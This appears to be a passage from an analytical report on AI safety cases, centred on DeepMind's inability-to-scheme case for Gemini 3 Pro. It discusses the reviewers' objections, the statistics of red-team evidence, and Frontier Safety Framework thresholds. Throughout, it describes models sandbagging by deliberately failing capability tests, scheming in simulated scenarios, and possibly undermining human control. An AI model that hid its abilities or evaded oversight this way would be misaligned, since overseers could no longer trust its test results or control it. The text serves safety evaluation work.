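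Several of these objections arose because the boundary of the system was unclear. The reviewers sketched a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the model, its memory, its tools, the software that coordinates its steps, and the people who review its work. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only the model. But memory and instructions can supply facts that the model could not have worked out, and coordinating software can combine harmless-looking steps into something harmful. DeepMind partly addressed the objection by giving Gemini 3 Pro supporting software for planning and reflection in the later tests, but it still did not test the system its staff would use.

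In their second counter-case, they dispute that people will oversee AI agents as effectively as they oversee staff, and in the third they argue that tests of a product cannot replace checks on the organisation that makes it. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind. The closest thing to one is the company's earlier list of weaknesses in its own argument, which included sandbagging and the narrowness of the tests.

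In August an overlapping team tried to reuse DeepMind's case for a hypothetical customer. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working beside people. It could build on a safety case for the model itself, but developers do not currently supply such cases. It also cannot simply assume that its own staff will oversee the agent as DeepMind's staff would.

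### From failed tests to an absent ability

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in use from red-team evaluations, which are tests where people or programs try to make the model misbehave. There must be enough data, the test inputs must represent those the model will meet in use, and the result must generalise beyond the particular test items.

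DeepMind's tests partly meet the first condition. Fifty attempts at a task without a success put an upper bound of about 6% on the model's success rate, by the rule of three. This is good evidence that the model cannot do the task reliably. A low success rate also gives some protection in practice, since a scheming model that usually fails will probably give itself away if somebody notices the failures. But repeating a task doesn't show how the model would do on different ones, and the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests of situational awareness.

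The inputs include a settings file on a Linux computer and a queue of customer-support tickets, which poorly represent real uses such as months of work on a company's code. DeepMind conceded that the results of its stealth tests might not apply to sabotage of code or research.

Nobody has shown that the results generalise either. For an inability argument, generalising would mean that a model fails the test items because it lacks the general ability, not because of some feature of the items. Poor planning or clumsy tool use would also explain many of the failures. As models improve at both, a later model could start passing with no change in its awareness, or reveal awareness that its clumsiness had hidden.

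Kaur also shows how to calculate what a failed test is worth. Compare the chance that a model *with* the ability would fail with the chance that a model *without* it would. The ratio of the two is the factor by which the test should change the odds that the model has the ability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of failure if able ÷ chance of failure if unable)

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. If a test of ability had the same success rates for models with and without the ability, one failure would multiply the odds that the model has the ability by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. Two independent failures would multiply them by one eighty-first.

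If there is an even chance that an able model would deliberately fail every test, its chance of failing one test becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. One failure then lowers the odds that the model is able only to 0.55 ÷ 0.9, or 61% of their original value. After two failures, they are at 62%. The second test adds nothing, because the same decision to hide explains both results. Kaur argues more generally that adding tests cannot overcome this limit when one strategy governs all of a model's answers. Measures that make sandbagging harder are therefore much more useful than additional tests of the same type.

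A developer can also measure how often a model tries to misbehave, separately from whether it could succeed. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and up to 8% when the testers' software pushed harder. It also reports more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. Rates this high are easy to measure with tests, but much lower rates are not. Kaur calculates that, in comparing a 1% rate of harm with a 0.5% rate, 138 tests without a harmful result halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014% and the alternative is again half that, even 100,000 such tests cannot halve the odds.

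Scheming that a model attempts only rarely would probably be in that range. Kaur concludes that developers need other evidence for such risks, not larger test sets, but rejects the view that safety tests are worthless because they cannot cover everything.

### How complete a safety case has to be

The argument over DeepMind's case is part of a wider dispute about what AI developers have borrowed from safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues, who want safety cases to cover development as well as release, point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because planes got through tests without crashing. They also criticise cases that offer evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. If developers drop most of the practices that made safety cases work elsewhere, they cannot cite success in nuclear power and aviation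 as a reason to use safety cases.

DeepMind's case fits this criticism fairly well, since it describes what the trained model failed to do and includes little about how the company built it. But an aircraft engineer can calculate how a design choice affects a part's strength, while AI developers have no comparably reliable way to predict how a training choice will affect a model's aims. A record of training decisions would help reviewers find mistakes, but it could not do what stress calculations did for the A380. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws a related distinction between problems that come from a lack of scientific consensus and those that come from neglecting accepted practice.

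Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby created Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers used. Their aim is *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. It is worth asking how confident to be in the conclusion only after the developer has resolved every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The reviewers found so many unresolved defeaters in DeepMind's case that they did not assess how confident to be in its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that testing a system's behaviour without understanding its inner workings cannot, by itself, justify a high-risk deployment.

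Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing a bad safety case, one written to confirm a decision already made, and that developers writing a good one collect evidence about risk throughout development.

Anthropic tried a graded approach in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, which combines several partial claims, among them that its model was weak at complex deception and lacked consistent dangerous goals. The report also relies on monitoring, and in it Anthropic admits that "we lack high confidence" in how well the tests drew out the model's abilities. It then examines specific routes to catastrophe one by one.

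Samuel Bowman of Anthropic described the work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). The analysis took six months, involved hundreds of people and covered nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. It found that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, and that they did not fit the usual division into arguments that a model is unable to cause harm, has good aims or is under control. If models can already do such things, a developer cannot rely on the inability argument alone.

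A partial safety case is better than none if the developer acts on the case's weaknesses. LILCO had weak evidence for its engines above 3,300 kW, so the licensing board limited them to that load. A developer with only weak evidence that a model cannot scheme can restrict what the model may do unsupervised. The danger is that a company will publish its doubts and then deploy the model as if it had resolved them.

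### Allowing for growth between tests

An inability argument also holds only for a limited time. The reviewers noted that developers are working to improve planning, awareness of context and understanding of other people's minds because these abilities make a model useful, and that scheming also requires them. Barrett and colleagues likewise had to address the possibility that a model would become more capable during the period their robot maker's safety case covered.

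DeepMind's main protection is a margin below its *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets lower *alert thresholds*, and a model that reaches one may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as if the model had.

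Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in its cybersecurity tests, which put it above the alert threshold. DeepMind then gave it 13 harder challenges that simulated whole attacks, and it solved none. The company concluded that the model was below the critical level but kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. The precaution was sensible, because failing all 13 does not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model can solve about a fifth of such challenges.

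The current rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), the newest version listed on DeepMind's website in July. DeepMind fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and DeepMind believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if faster progress makes the margin inadequate.

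The right margin between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on how fast abilities grow. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows about 1.9-fold in the four months between assessments, so an alert threshold at half the critical level would be just low enough. If growth were twice as fast, the length would rise about 3.6-fold, and a model could go from below the alert threshold to well past the critical level between two assessments. Stealth may not grow at the same rate as task length, and DeepMind has published no comparable growth rate for it.

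In version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), Google DeepMind treated its two critical levels for misalignment as illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 makes the lower one a *tracked* level, a category for risks of significant but not severe harm. A model reaches this level when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

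This is stricter in one respect, because DeepMind must now regularly assess the risk from any model at that level, including risks from its own staff's use. It is looser in others. The framework requires alert thresholds and a safety case only for critical levels, so a model could gain the abilities that the 2025 safety case said it lacked without DeepMind having to write a new safety case. Version 3.1 also drops the higher misalignment level, for models that could undermine human control even under monitoring. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical commentary, calls the definition of the tracked level vague and says it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

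DeepMind's framework also allows it to apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This matters most for AI-accelerated research, because a model reaches that critical level only after it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result, but an alert threshold should give earlier warning.

If the company adds safeguards early, it doesn't have to build a test hard enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold. If its forecast of progress is wrong, the main downside is unnecessary precautions. But the company makes the forecast itself, and the framework lets it judge when early safeguards are appropriate.
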